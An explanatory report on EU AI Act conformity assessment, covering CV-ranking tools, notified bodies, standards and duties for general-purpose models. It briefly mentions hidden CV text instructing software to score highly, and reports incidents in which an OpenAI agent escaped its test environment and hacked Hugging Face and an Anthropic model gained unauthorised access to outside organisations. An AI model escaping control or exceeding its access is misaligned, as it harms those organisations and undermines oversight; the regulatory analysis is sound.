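A company could thus sell one copy of its CV-ranking tool in November 2027 and keep selling the same version for years without an assessment. A competitor that launches a better tool in January 2028 would have to assess it first. Huber's objection to screening only new products applies here, because the rule favours old designs and gives providers a reason to postpone improvements that would count as significant changes. The advantage may not last long if the software needs frequent redesign.

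### The dispute over self-assessment and the exemption

The Commission's 2021 proposal treated every system with a listed use as high-risk. Parliament and the Council added the exemption during negotiations. In September 2023, more than 100 civil-society organisations, including European Digital Rights and Access Now, asked them to remove it. They argued that companies would decide for themselves whether the Act's main duties applied to them, and would have an obvious interest in deciding that they did not. The final Act kept the exemption but made it unavailable to systems that profile people, and required systems that rely on it to be registered.

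In November 2025 the Commission proposed ending the registration of exempted systems to reduce paperwork. The EU's data-protection authorities objected that this would weaken accountability. The European Parliament and Council kept registration, which they called crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, but shortened the form. Providers no longer have to summarise their reasons, so the public can see which condition a provider relies on but not why it thinks its system meets that condition.

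Industry's main complaint has been uncertainty. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause because the rules were unclear and overlapping. The complaint had merit, as the Commission then missed its February 2026 deadline for the classification guidelines (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). When the appliedAI Institute, a German organisation, tried in 2023 to classify 106 company AI systems under the draft Act, it could not clearly place 40% of them. But this uncertainty also weakens the case for letting companies classify their own systems, since even an honest provider may classify a system wrongly.

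In 2021 the EU's data-protection authorities recommended outside assessment for high-risk AI in general. The legislators limited outside assessment, at least at first, because professional certifiers had experience with product safety but little with harms such as discrimination. The Commission can extend the Annex VII procedure to other listed uses if self-assessment proves ineffective and there are enough notified bodies.

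Evidence on assessors whom the maker chooses and pays suggests that outside assessment would not necessarily be strict. The exemption is a more serious weakness than self-assessment, because a provider that self-assesses a high-risk system must still meet all the requirements and compile evidence that an authority can inspect, while a provider that wrongly claims the exemption does neither. Authorities could find out how often this happens by checking a random sample of exempted systems, rather than mainly suspicious cases, as ECHA does with chemicals.

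## Carrying out the assessment under the AI Act

The CV-ranking tool is high-risk because it is used in hiring, so before selling it the provider must show that it meets Articles 9 to 15 of the Act. These articles contain almost no numbers. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The provider must therefore decide what to measure, on which people, and what result counts as a pass.

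### Turning seven articles into evidence

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) breaks each legal requirement into smaller ones and matches those to specific checks. The table applies this method to the CV tool. Its measurements are examples that the Act does not prescribe.

| Article | What the provider must show | A possible measurement |
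|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | It has identified foreseeable risks, reduced them and tested the system against limits it chose beforehand | How many of 500 CVs score lower when the only change is a two-year career break |
| 10, data | The data suit the purpose and represent the people and place of use | Test applicants by sex, age band and occupation, compared with a typical customer's applicants |
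| 11, technical documentation | The file lets an authority judge compliance | Whether a colleague outside the team can repeat the main test from the file and get the same error rate to within half a point |
| 12, record-keeping | The software logs the events needed to trace problems | How many of 300 randomly chosen rankings the provider can reconstruct from the logs |
| 13, instructions | Customers can interpret the scores and know the tool's limits | How many of 30 recruiters can name the excluded uses after reading the instructions |
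| 14, human oversight | A person can understand, ignore and override the output | How often recruiters find a strong candidate whom testers have deliberately ranked too low, in 200 trials |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The tool performs consistently and resists faults and attacks | Wrongful rejections by group, and how many of 1,000 CVs gain points from hidden text that tells the software to score them highly |

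The provider starts by listing the risks. In its example of a tool that ranks job candidates, the European Commission mentions low rankings for candidates of a certain gender or with disabilities. The UK government's *Responsible AI in Recruitment* adds the exclusion of applicants who have little access to technology or little experience with it. The provider then needs a measurement and a limit for each risk.

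Suppose experienced recruiters read 4,000 past applications and judge 600 women and 600 men to be qualified. The tool gives 90 of these women (15%) and 60 of the men (10%) a score too low for any shortlist. The gap is 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.3 to 8.7, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With only 60 people in each group, the same rates would give an interval from −7 to 17, and the test would be almost uninformative. If the provider's limit is a gap of 3 points, the provider should require the whole interval to lie below that limit. At a 10% error rate, this would take about 770 qualified people in each group, even if the test found no gap.

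Sex and age are ordinary personal data, but ethnicity and disability belong to special categories that EU law protects more strictly. Under Article 4a, which the European Union added in July 2026, a provider may use special-category data to find and correct bias only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. The provider must delete the data once it has corrected the bias and may not pass them to anyone else, which makes it harder to hire an outside tester.

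Paired CVs avoid some of these problems, because the tester invents the applicants. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 language models pairs of profiles that differed only in the name, one typical of Black Americans and the other of white Americans. Each model judged 24,024 pairs, deciding whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, invited only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43. With 500 pairs, the margin of error would have been about 2.1 points, large enough to hide the gap. The 13 newer models showed either no clear gap or a gap of up to 3 points in favour of Black-named candidates.

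A provider can copy this method but cannot reuse its results. Testing a tool for Polish hospitals, for example, requires Polish names, real nursing vacancies and the tool's own scoring instructions. Including a CV without a name also helps. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), one model scored an underqualified CV lower under Black, Hispanic and white names than with no name. Comparing only the named groups could miss this effect. Paired CVs also cannot show whether the tool picks good candidates, since a tool that scored at random would show no bias on average.

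Human oversight also needs testing. If recruiters find one in five of the wrongly rejected candidates, their review cuts the women's error rate from 15% to 12%. If the screen shows only the top five candidates, even recruiters whom the provider has trained well can't find any of the wrongly rejected ones.

### From the file to the CE mark

Under Annex VI, the provider of the CV tool does the whole assessment itself. Together with the formalities that follow, it has six steps:

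1. It verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17.
2. It examines the technical documentation to decide whether the tool meets the requirements.
3. It checks that the way it developed the tool, and its plan for monitoring it, match the documentation.
4. It signs an EU declaration of conformity and keeps it, with the documentation, for ten years.
5. It applies the CE mark, in digital form if it supplies the tool only digitally.
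6. It registers itself and the tool in the EU database.

The third step can catch serious errors, though it is easy to treat as a formality. Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX covered an earlier revision of the software than the one the FAA certified.

Many companies are already certified under ISO 9001, the general quality standard, or ISO/IEC 42001, which covers AI management. BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026) compares both with Article 17. Neither covers a strategy for conformity assessment, the reporting of serious incidents or communication with authorities, so a company with both certificates still has to write procedures for these. Small and medium-sized companies may meet some parts of Article 17 in a simplified way and use a shorter documentation form, which notified bodies must accept.

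After the sale, the provider must collect and analyse data on how the tool performs. The plan for this monitoring is part of the technical documentation, so it has to exist before release. The Commission must publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for listed uses apply. The provider must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them. These include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as bans on discrimination.

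Customers' ordinary records will not show the tool's worst mistakes, which are wrongful rejections. An employer learns how well the people it hired do the job, but not how well the rejected applicants would have done it. To keep measuring wrongful rejections, the provider needs customers' recruiters to read a random sample of low-scoring CVs, and should require this in the sales contract.

### What a notified body adds

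A company that sells face identification to football stadiums may need a notified body. The European Commission's *Annex VII* gives the procedure. The company files one application for its quality management system and another for the product's technical documentation. In each, it declares that it has not filed the same application with another notified body.

The notified body audits the quality system against Article 17 and then examines the documentation. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training and test data. It can demand more evidence or further tests, and if the company's tests do not satisfy it, it must run its own. It may examine the trained model and its parameters only after other reasonable means have proved insufficient. This restriction probably matters little for face identification, because running the system on new photographs reveals more about its errors than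 examining its parameters does. But to run such tests, the body needs its own photographs of enough people from each group.

If the system passes, the body issues a certificate that is valid for up to four years for listed uses and five for products, and can be renewed after reassessment. If it fails, the body must give detailed reasons. If the training data is at fault, the company must retrain the system before applying again. The company can appeal against a refusal, but it can't resubmit the same system with the same file, according to the *Conformity assessment guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency. As a guide to timing, AESIA cites medical devices in Spain, where certification used to take 6 to 12 months on average and now takes up to 18.

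After certification, the notified body carries out periodic audits, during which it may run more tests, and the company must let it into the premises where it develops the system. Annex VII sets no minimum frequency for these audits and does not require unannounced visits, though EU law has required both for medical devices since the reforms that followed the PIP scandal. As with medical devices, the company normally chooses and pays the body, so without these requirements an honest auditor is less likely to catch a company that deceives it.

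### When the system changes

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that the Act deals with later changes through monitoring and, after a substantial modification, a new assessment. The table applies this rule to the CV tool, including the exception for changes the provider planned in the first assessment.

| Change to the CV tool | Likely consequence |
|---|---|
| Quarterly retraining on new applications, with the tests and limits described in the first file | No new assessment if the new version passes |
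| A clearer display of the same scores | No new assessment, unless it affects human oversight |
| A different underlying language model, which the file did not foresee | New assessment if the change affects compliance, which is likely |
| A new function that predicts which employees will resign | New assessment, because the purpose has changed |

Replacing the model is risky because the results of a bias test may not carry over to the new one. Using paired CVs, Gao and colleagues tested three successive OpenAI models and found a gap of 2.12 points in favour of white-named candidates in the first, a gap of 0.61 points in favour of Black-named candidates in the second, and no clear gap in the third.

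The CV tool's provider decides for itself whether a change is substantial. Nobody outside the company approves its plan for updates, whereas the FDA authorises such plans for medical devices. Under Annex VII, a provider must tell the notified body about any change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose. The notified body then decides whether to add a supplement to the certificate or require a new assessment.

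A tool that keeps learning from recruiters' choices also tends to reinforce its own rankings, because recruiters mostly choose from the candidates it ranks highly. Article 15 requires providers to deal with such feedback loops. The random sample of low-scoring CVs would help here too, because it includes candidates the tool did not recommend.

### Standards and assessors at the end of 2026

Providers have had to prepare without most of the standards that the Act relies on. The Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which it later moved to August 2026, according to the Council of the EU. CEN and CENELEC, the two European standards organisations responsible, reported in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that they had asked for a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They aimed to have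 the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first finished standard, EN 18286, which covers the quality management system. The Commission then cited the standard in the Official Journal, and it has applied since 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A provider that follows it can therefore be presumed to meet the corresponding parts of Article 17.

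EN 18286 does not create a presumption of conformity for Articles 9 to 15. The provider of the CV tool may assess it without standards, but must itself justify every measurement and limit. The stadium company must use a notified body until standards or common specifications for those articles exist.

National conformity assessment frameworks are also late. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amendment, does not give the number of notified bodies that member states have designated. A provider can look up designated bodies in NANDO, the Commission's public database, and should check that a body's designation covers its kind of system.

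The amendment temporarily lets bodies that already assess products such as medical devices assess them against the AI requirements as well. This power began on 27 July 2026 and lasts 18 months. To use it, a body must already have passed checks on its independence and competence, including its staff's knowledge of the relevant AI technology. The body must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, and can use a single application for both laws where the product law allows.

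The high-risk rules for products apply only from 2 August 2028, about six months after that power ends. The power therefore helps manufacturers that want an early assessment, but it does not guarantee that there will be enough assessors when the rules take effect. The amendment also does not make clear whether a body that has applied on time can continue while it waits for a decision. A manufacturer planning a launch in late 2028 should ask its notified body now when the body intends to apply.

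A new Annex XIV lists 22 codes, and a body may assess only the kinds of system covered by the codes in its designation. Eleven codes match product laws, three match the biometric uses and eight describe technologies, such as generative AI or software that processes images. A body assessing the radiology triage tool would need the code for medical devices and the one for images. The codes should prevent a body that specialises in lifts from certifying a language model, but they are broad. One covers all generative AI, and another covers "emerging" technologies, including AI agents.

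### What an assessment costs

The Commission's 2021 impact assessment is now mainly of historical interest because its figures predate the final Act and all its standards. For a high-risk system that cost about €170,000 to develop, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000–7,000 and verification another €3,000–7,500. The study behind it estimated that a company without a quality management system would spend €193,000–330,000 to set one up.

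*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes to the Commission an estimate of €23,850–40,400 in additional costs per system for certain high-risk systems. Good testing could use up most of that. If two recruiters each spend five minutes on each of the 4,000 applications in the example above, they need 667 hours, which costs about €33,000 at €50 an hour. A provider that sells the tool to three employers cannot spread this cost as easily as one that sells it to 500, so it has a stronger incentive to test on too few people.

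### What trial assessments found hard to verify

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, tried to certify software that recognises emotions from faces, originally part of an interactive art installation. They used a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. Their starting model came with too little data on race and age to test it for fairness, so they had to find other datasets. Their tests then showed uneven performance and gaps in the documentation. They fixed these faults and the new version passed, but they had time to cover only two of the catalogue's six areas, reliability and fairness. Nobody maintained the original model, so they had rebuilt it themselves. They could fix it only because they had done so, and a company that buys its model may not be able to do the same.

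A pilot on a real hiring tool ran into different problems. AI Verify Foundation's *Fairly AI x Mind* (2025) reports that the testers struggled to create realistic fictional candidates without unintended differences between them, and to define good and bad answers objectively. The language model's outputs also varied and drifted. The testers checked that good answers scored above the average and bad ones below it, and compared the scores with those of a second language model. Both checks are weak, since a crude tool can separate very good answers from very bad ones, and two models can agree because they share a bias.

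An outside reader can spot many poor assessments from the file alone. These are warning signs:

- The intended purpose is vague. "Supports HR decisions" names no occupation, country or stage of hiring, so nobody can say whether the test data were suitable.
- The provider set its limits after testing. Dated records should show that each limit came before the result.
- The test data do not resemble the setting of use, for example American software engineers' CVs for a tool that ranks French nurses.
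- The file gives one overall error rate, or rates by group without the number of people in each.
- The provider lists human review as a safeguard but has not measured how many errors reviewers catch.
- The version on sale is newer than the version tested, and no record explains the difference.

### Standards and fundamental rights

Critics of the Act's approach object that a technical standard can't settle a question of fundamental rights. EU equality law sets no fixed limit on how far outcomes may differ between groups. A court asks whether a practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage and, if so, whether a legitimate aim justifies it and the means are appropriate and necessary. The answer may differ between a hospital short of nurses and a bank with a thousand applicants for each post.

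Even the choice of measure can decide whether a tool passes. In the earlier example, the tool kept 85% of qualified women and 90% of qualified men. An American rule of thumb treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of discrimination. The ratio here is 94%, so the tool would pass easily. It would fail a rule against any statistically significant gap. A committee that wrote either rule into a standard would be deciding a question of discrimination law.

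Critics also question who makes such decisions, because standards organisations are private and companies can more easily afford to send experts than civil-society groups can. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has asked the Commission how transparent and inclusive the work on AI standards is. The standards organisations have set up a task group to widen participation.

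Defenders of the approach reply that standards are voluntary and do not replace the law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews the substance of each standard before citing it. A citation creates only a presumption of conformity, which an authority can challenge. A rejected applicant can still sue under equality law. In a 2016 case about building materials, the EU's Court of Justice also held that it can interpret harmonised standards because they form part of EU law.

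The objection is strong against a standard that fixes an acceptable gap between women and men, but much weaker against one that specifies how to measure the gap, how many people to test and what to publish. Without standards, the provider of the CV tool, rather than legislators or judges, would choose the limit and record it in a file that the public never sees. A court would consider it only if someone sued. Standards could reduce the provider's discretion by requiring it to publish the gap and its margin of error, which would give equality bodies and courts the evidence to decide whether the gap is lawful.

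## What the EU requires before a general-purpose model is released

A company can release a general-purpose model in the EU without a conformity assessment, a certificate or anyone's approval. This applies even to models with systemic risk, the AI Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The provider of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model and reduce its risks. But the provider decides for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it does not have to wait for the Commission to reply before release.

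The table gives the steps for a provider that follows the EU's voluntary code of practice.

| When | What the provider does | Where the duty comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Within two weeks of knowing that training will pass 10²⁵ operations | Notifies the Commission | AI Act |
| Within four weeks of that notification | Adopts a safety framework | Code |
| During development | Runs lighter tests at points it has set in advance | Code |
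| Before release | Assesses the systemic risks in full and decides whether they are acceptable | AI Act, with the steps in the code |
| By release | Has its documentation ready, publishes a summary of the training data and sends a report to the AI Office | AI Act and code |
| After release | Reports serious incidents and keeps the report up to date | AI Act and code |

### The compute presumption

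A model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because nobody can measure capabilities before training, Article 51 also presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications).

A provider can estimate the figure with a standard formula:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

*N* is the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) in the model, and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve that prediction.

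Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The training took 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the threshold.

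The total also includes operations used for later training and for creating artificial training data. A model whose main training run used 8 × 10²⁴ operations would cross the threshold if the provider used another 3 × 10²⁴ to teach it to reason.

A provider can also estimate training compute from its hardware. If 16,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they reach 10²⁵ operations in about 18 days. Because a company reserves its chips and chooses its data in advance, it usually knows before training starts whether it will cross the threshold.

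The presumption is easy to apply, but it measures the computation used to train a model, not what the model can do. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. R1 did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. A threshold based on computation will miss more models like R1 as developers learn to train efficiently. It can also catch large models that have fallen behind the leading ones. The Act provides a way to correct each of these errors.

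### Notification, rebuttal and designation

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, according to the law's text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page. The deadline can therefore pass months before release. The notification does not start a waiting period, unlike the notice an American chemical company sends to the EPA.

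When it notifies the Commission, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. For example, it might show that the model scores far below current leading models on a wide range of tests. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model remains classified as having systemic risk.

The European Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk even if the presumption doesn't cover it. It may do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. The criteria include the model's test results, number of users and access to tools. Six months after designation, the provider can ask for a reassessment, but only for new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, so customers should be able to check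 a model's status.

### Duties that apply at release

Article 53 applies to every general-purpose model, with or without systemic risk. The provider must write technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. It must also give companies that build on the model the information they need, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free, open-source models don't have to write the technical documentation or inform companies that build on the model, unless the model has systemic risk. Under Article 54, a provider from outside the EU must normally appoint a representative in the EU before release.

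Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering.

According to the Act's *Recital 97*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, these duties apply once the model is on the market. Selling access over the internet or building the model into the company's own product counts as placing it on the market. Under another recital, the provider should carry out the evaluations particularly before the first release. A company that releases a model before testing it is therefore in breach from the first day, but no official has to check beforehand.

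The Act is less clear about models that a company does not release. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. Under Recital 97, the duties should also not apply to purely internal uses that affect no one's rights and are not essential to a product or service for others, but models with systemic risk should always be subject to them. If a company uses an unreleased model to write its software, the Act could be read as either imposing the duties or exempting the company from them.

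Later changes rarely create a new model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model remains the same model however its original provider changes it after the main training run. Another company that modifies the model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For Llama 3.1, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, far more than a recruitment firm would use to adapt a model to rank CVs.

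### The code of practice as a pre-release procedure

Article 55 does not say which tests to run or how much risk is too much. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies a procedure. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

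A provider first writes a Safety and Security Framework. It sets out when the provider will test its models, what level of risk it will accept, what safeguards it will add as capabilities grow, and who in the company is responsible. The provider sends the AI Office a copy within five business days of adopting it.

For each model, the provider then identifies the systemic risks. It must always consider four:

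- helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- humans losing control of the model;
- enabling serious cyberattacks;
- manipulating people on a large scale.

It must also look for others, for example to public health or fundamental rights, and describe how each could lead to harm.

Next, the provider evaluates the model. It may use question sets, simulated tasks, attacks by specialist testers, or studies that compare what people can do with and without the model. The testers have to try hard to bring out the model's full abilities, because a criminal would do the same. The provider combines the results with other evidence, such as past incidents, to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is.

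The provider then decides whether the risk is acceptable by comparing the results with tiers that it defined in its framework, usually in terms of what the model can do. It must leave a safety margin for errors in the tests. Suppose volunteers with no laboratory training use the model to help them write plans for growing a dangerous virus, and experts give the plans an average score of 12 out of 20. A provider that set its limit at 15 with a margin of 2 would accept this result, because 12 is below 13. With a margin of 4, it would have to reject the same result. The code requires the provider to justify these numbers but does not set them.

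If the risk is unacceptable, the provider must not release the model as planned. It can add safeguards and repeat the assessment, restrict access, or hold the model back. A signatory that released the model anyway would break the code, and probably the Act. The AI Office would find it harder to fault a signatory for setting its limit for acceptable risk too high, because it would have to show that the limit itself was unreasonable.

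As a partial check on this judgement, the code requires qualified independent evaluators to test the model as well, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the provider searched early enough and found nobody qualified. The provider selects the evaluators, so the incentive problem that affects notified bodies could arise here too. The evaluators also cannot veto the release, and their findings go into the provider's own assessment.

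Finally, the provider writes a Model Report, which describes the model, the tests, the safeguards and the reasons for releasing it. The AI Office must have the report by the time the model goes on the market. A provider acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it promptly supplies an interim version with its reasons for release. The AI Office may therefore receive the full report on a frontier model as late as three weeks after release, whereas the EU's chemicals agency has three weeks before a chemical is sold to check that the company's file is complete.

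For its most capable models, the provider must normally update the report at least every six months. It must update it sooner if something undermines its reasons for considering the risk acceptable, such as a new way to bypass the safeguards.

### Why the code gives no presumption of conformity

A general-purpose model, like a high-risk system, can gain a presumption of conformity by meeting a harmonised standard or common specifications that the Commission adopts. Until a harmonised standard exists, providers may use the code of practice to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission judged it adequate for that purpose in August 2025. But the European Parliament and Council stated in the 2026 amendment that codes of practice have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity, and for that reason removed the Commission's power to approve a code by a formal legal act.

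In a dispute, a provider can cite the code as evidence that its virus test was adequate, but the AI Office can disagree without first having to overturn a presumption of conformity. Such a presumption would also suit this code badly, because the code leaves the most important limits to the provider. The AI Office would have to presume that a limit was lawful because the provider had chosen it by the right procedure.

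A company that does not sign the code of practice has the same duties under the Act and must show the Commission that it meets them by other means. Companies that sign have less to explain, but the Commission can still enforce the Act against them.

### What the AI Office can do

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, although models released before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. In the year before that, the AI Office held technical discussions with providers about their risk assessments. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these discussions the tool of first choice and says that the AI Office may use its formal powers if the discussions are not enough.

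Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the office's powers as designed to escalate from demanding documents to evaluating the model to requiring measures. Under the European Commission's *Article 92* text, the AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance only if the documents it has obtained are insufficient, but it can go straight to an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

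The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, sets out how an evaluation works. The Commission can demand access to the source code, the model's parameters and the computers that run it. This access can match or exceed what the provider's own employees have, as long as it suits the purpose of the evaluation. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging, so that the provider cannot see the evaluators' questions and prepare for them. It can appoint outside experts, and when judging their independence it must consider any contracts they had with providers over at least the previous 12 months.

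These terms are much better for the evaluator than the ones that apply to a notified body, which may examine a model's parameters only as a last resort. Whether the AI Office can make full use of them depends on its staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began.

*Article 93* of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. A request to withdraw the model has no such condition, though it must be necessary and appropriate. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses a request. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever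 is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could have to pay €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply.

If a model runs only on its provider's computers, the provider can comply with a recall by switching it off. If people have downloaded the model's parameters, only action before release would have been fully effective.

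The implementing regulation gives the Commission the closest thing the EU has to a power to block a release. Before opening formal proceedings, the Commission may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. This requires both an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, and a *prima facie* finding that the provider has broken the Act. The second condition will be hard to meet before release, because most of the provider's duties do not yet apply. Failure to notify the Commission might satisfy it, since that duty begins earlier.

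A company might also challenge such an order in court. The Commission's own implementing regulation provides for interim measures, but the articles of the Act that list its powers over models do not. Until the Commission has used this power and a court has reviewed it, designers of similar systems should not assume that it can block a model's release.

### How the Commission has used these powers

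The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed this first use of the powers in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The requests went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

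They followed several incidents that summer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a report by Euronews, describes two of them. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Excluding models still in development is a weakness, because a model can do damage during testing, before most of the provider's duties apply.

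According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), a Commission spokesperson said in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had instead asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

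Since 31 July 2026, a company that builds a product on another company's model has been able to report a suspected breach to the European Commission through the *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). For example, the maker of a CV-ranking tool could complain if its model supplier withheld documentation it needs for its own assessment.

### Systems for which the Commission is responsible

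The Commission is responsible for conformity assessment before sale in one case, which involves AI systems, not models. Under Article 75, as amended in 2026, the AI Office is responsible for assessing high-risk systems it supervises when Article 43 requires an outside assessor.

The AI Office supervises two kinds of AI systems. The first kind is built on a general-purpose model by the model's provider or another company in the same corporate group. It excludes products under Annex I, systems for critical infrastructure or the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. The second kind is, or is part of, an online platform or search engine that the EU has designated as very large because it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

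Since biometric systems are the only listed uses that can need an outside assessor, these conditions leave very few systems.

| System | Who is responsible for an outside assessment |
|---|---|
| A model developer's own tool for detecting customers' emotions from their voices | The Commission, if the tool needs one |
| The same tool, built by a start-up on another company's model | The start-up, which hires a notified body |
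| A very large platform's feature for reading emotions in users' videos, built on any model | The Commission, if the feature needs one |
| A model developer's own CV-ranking tool | Nobody, because the developer assesses it alone |
| A model developer's own radiology tool | The developer, under medical device law |

Only the rule for the first group excludes Annex I products. Read literally, the amendment would therefore also make the Commission responsible for an AI medical device built into a very large search engine, if device law requires a notified body. The legislators may not have intended this, and a company planning such a product should ask the AI Office before applying.

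Even in these cases, a notified body does the testing on the Commission's behalf and at the provider's expense. If the body does poor work, the Commission can withdraw the task at once. The provider applies to the Commission and apparently does not choose the body, which removes one of the incentives for leniency that the Gujarat pollution experiment addressed. The rules for listed uses apply from 2 December 2027, so no such assessment will be compulsory before then. An assessment would cover only the emotion-detection tool, and the developer could sell the underlying model for other purposes without one.

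### How models came to be treated this way

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI by its use and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. The Council's position of December 2022 came closest to requiring a conformity assessment. It would have applied adapted high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes, and providers would have assessed their own systems. A provider could have avoided these requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions.

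OpenAI had released ChatGPT a few days earlier, and its success changed the debate. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed duties for foundation models, its term for large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Providers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, involve independent experts in testing and register each model in an EU database. That October Spain, which was negotiating for the member states, suggested stricter rules for the most capable models, including tests by outside specialists.

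France, Germany and Italy objected in November. They wanted to regulate the uses of AI and leave models to codes of conduct, at first without penalties. They worried about holding back European developers, and two of those developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had lobbied against binding rules. Parliament's negotiators replied that companies building on a model could not fix risks that only its developer could test for or remove. Parliament's argument was stronger for dangers such as help with weapons, which come from the model's abilities and not from any one customer's product.

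In the agreement of December 2023, Parliament obtained binding duties and fines, while the three governments obtained codes of practice as the main way to comply and a threshold that few models, and perhaps no European ones, exceeded at the time. None of the main negotiating positions would have required official approval or a certificate from an outside body, so the negotiators did not drop a licensing scheme at the last moment.

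Pressure for lighter rules continued after the Act passed. In July 2025 the European companies that asked for a two-year pause wanted it to cover the model rules too. Mistral supported that request, then signed the code within days. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The complaint about uncertainty has some merit, because signatories take on detailed commitments without getting a presumption of conformity. The 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules but left the model duties in force.

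Those who want a stricter regime are mostly asking the Commission to use the powers it already has. In November 2026, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote to EU leaders, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. As Uuk reports, they asked the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers report about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify figures such as training computation and test results. The AI Office may already legally check test results by running the model itself, but to verify training computation it would also need records of the chips used and how long they ran.

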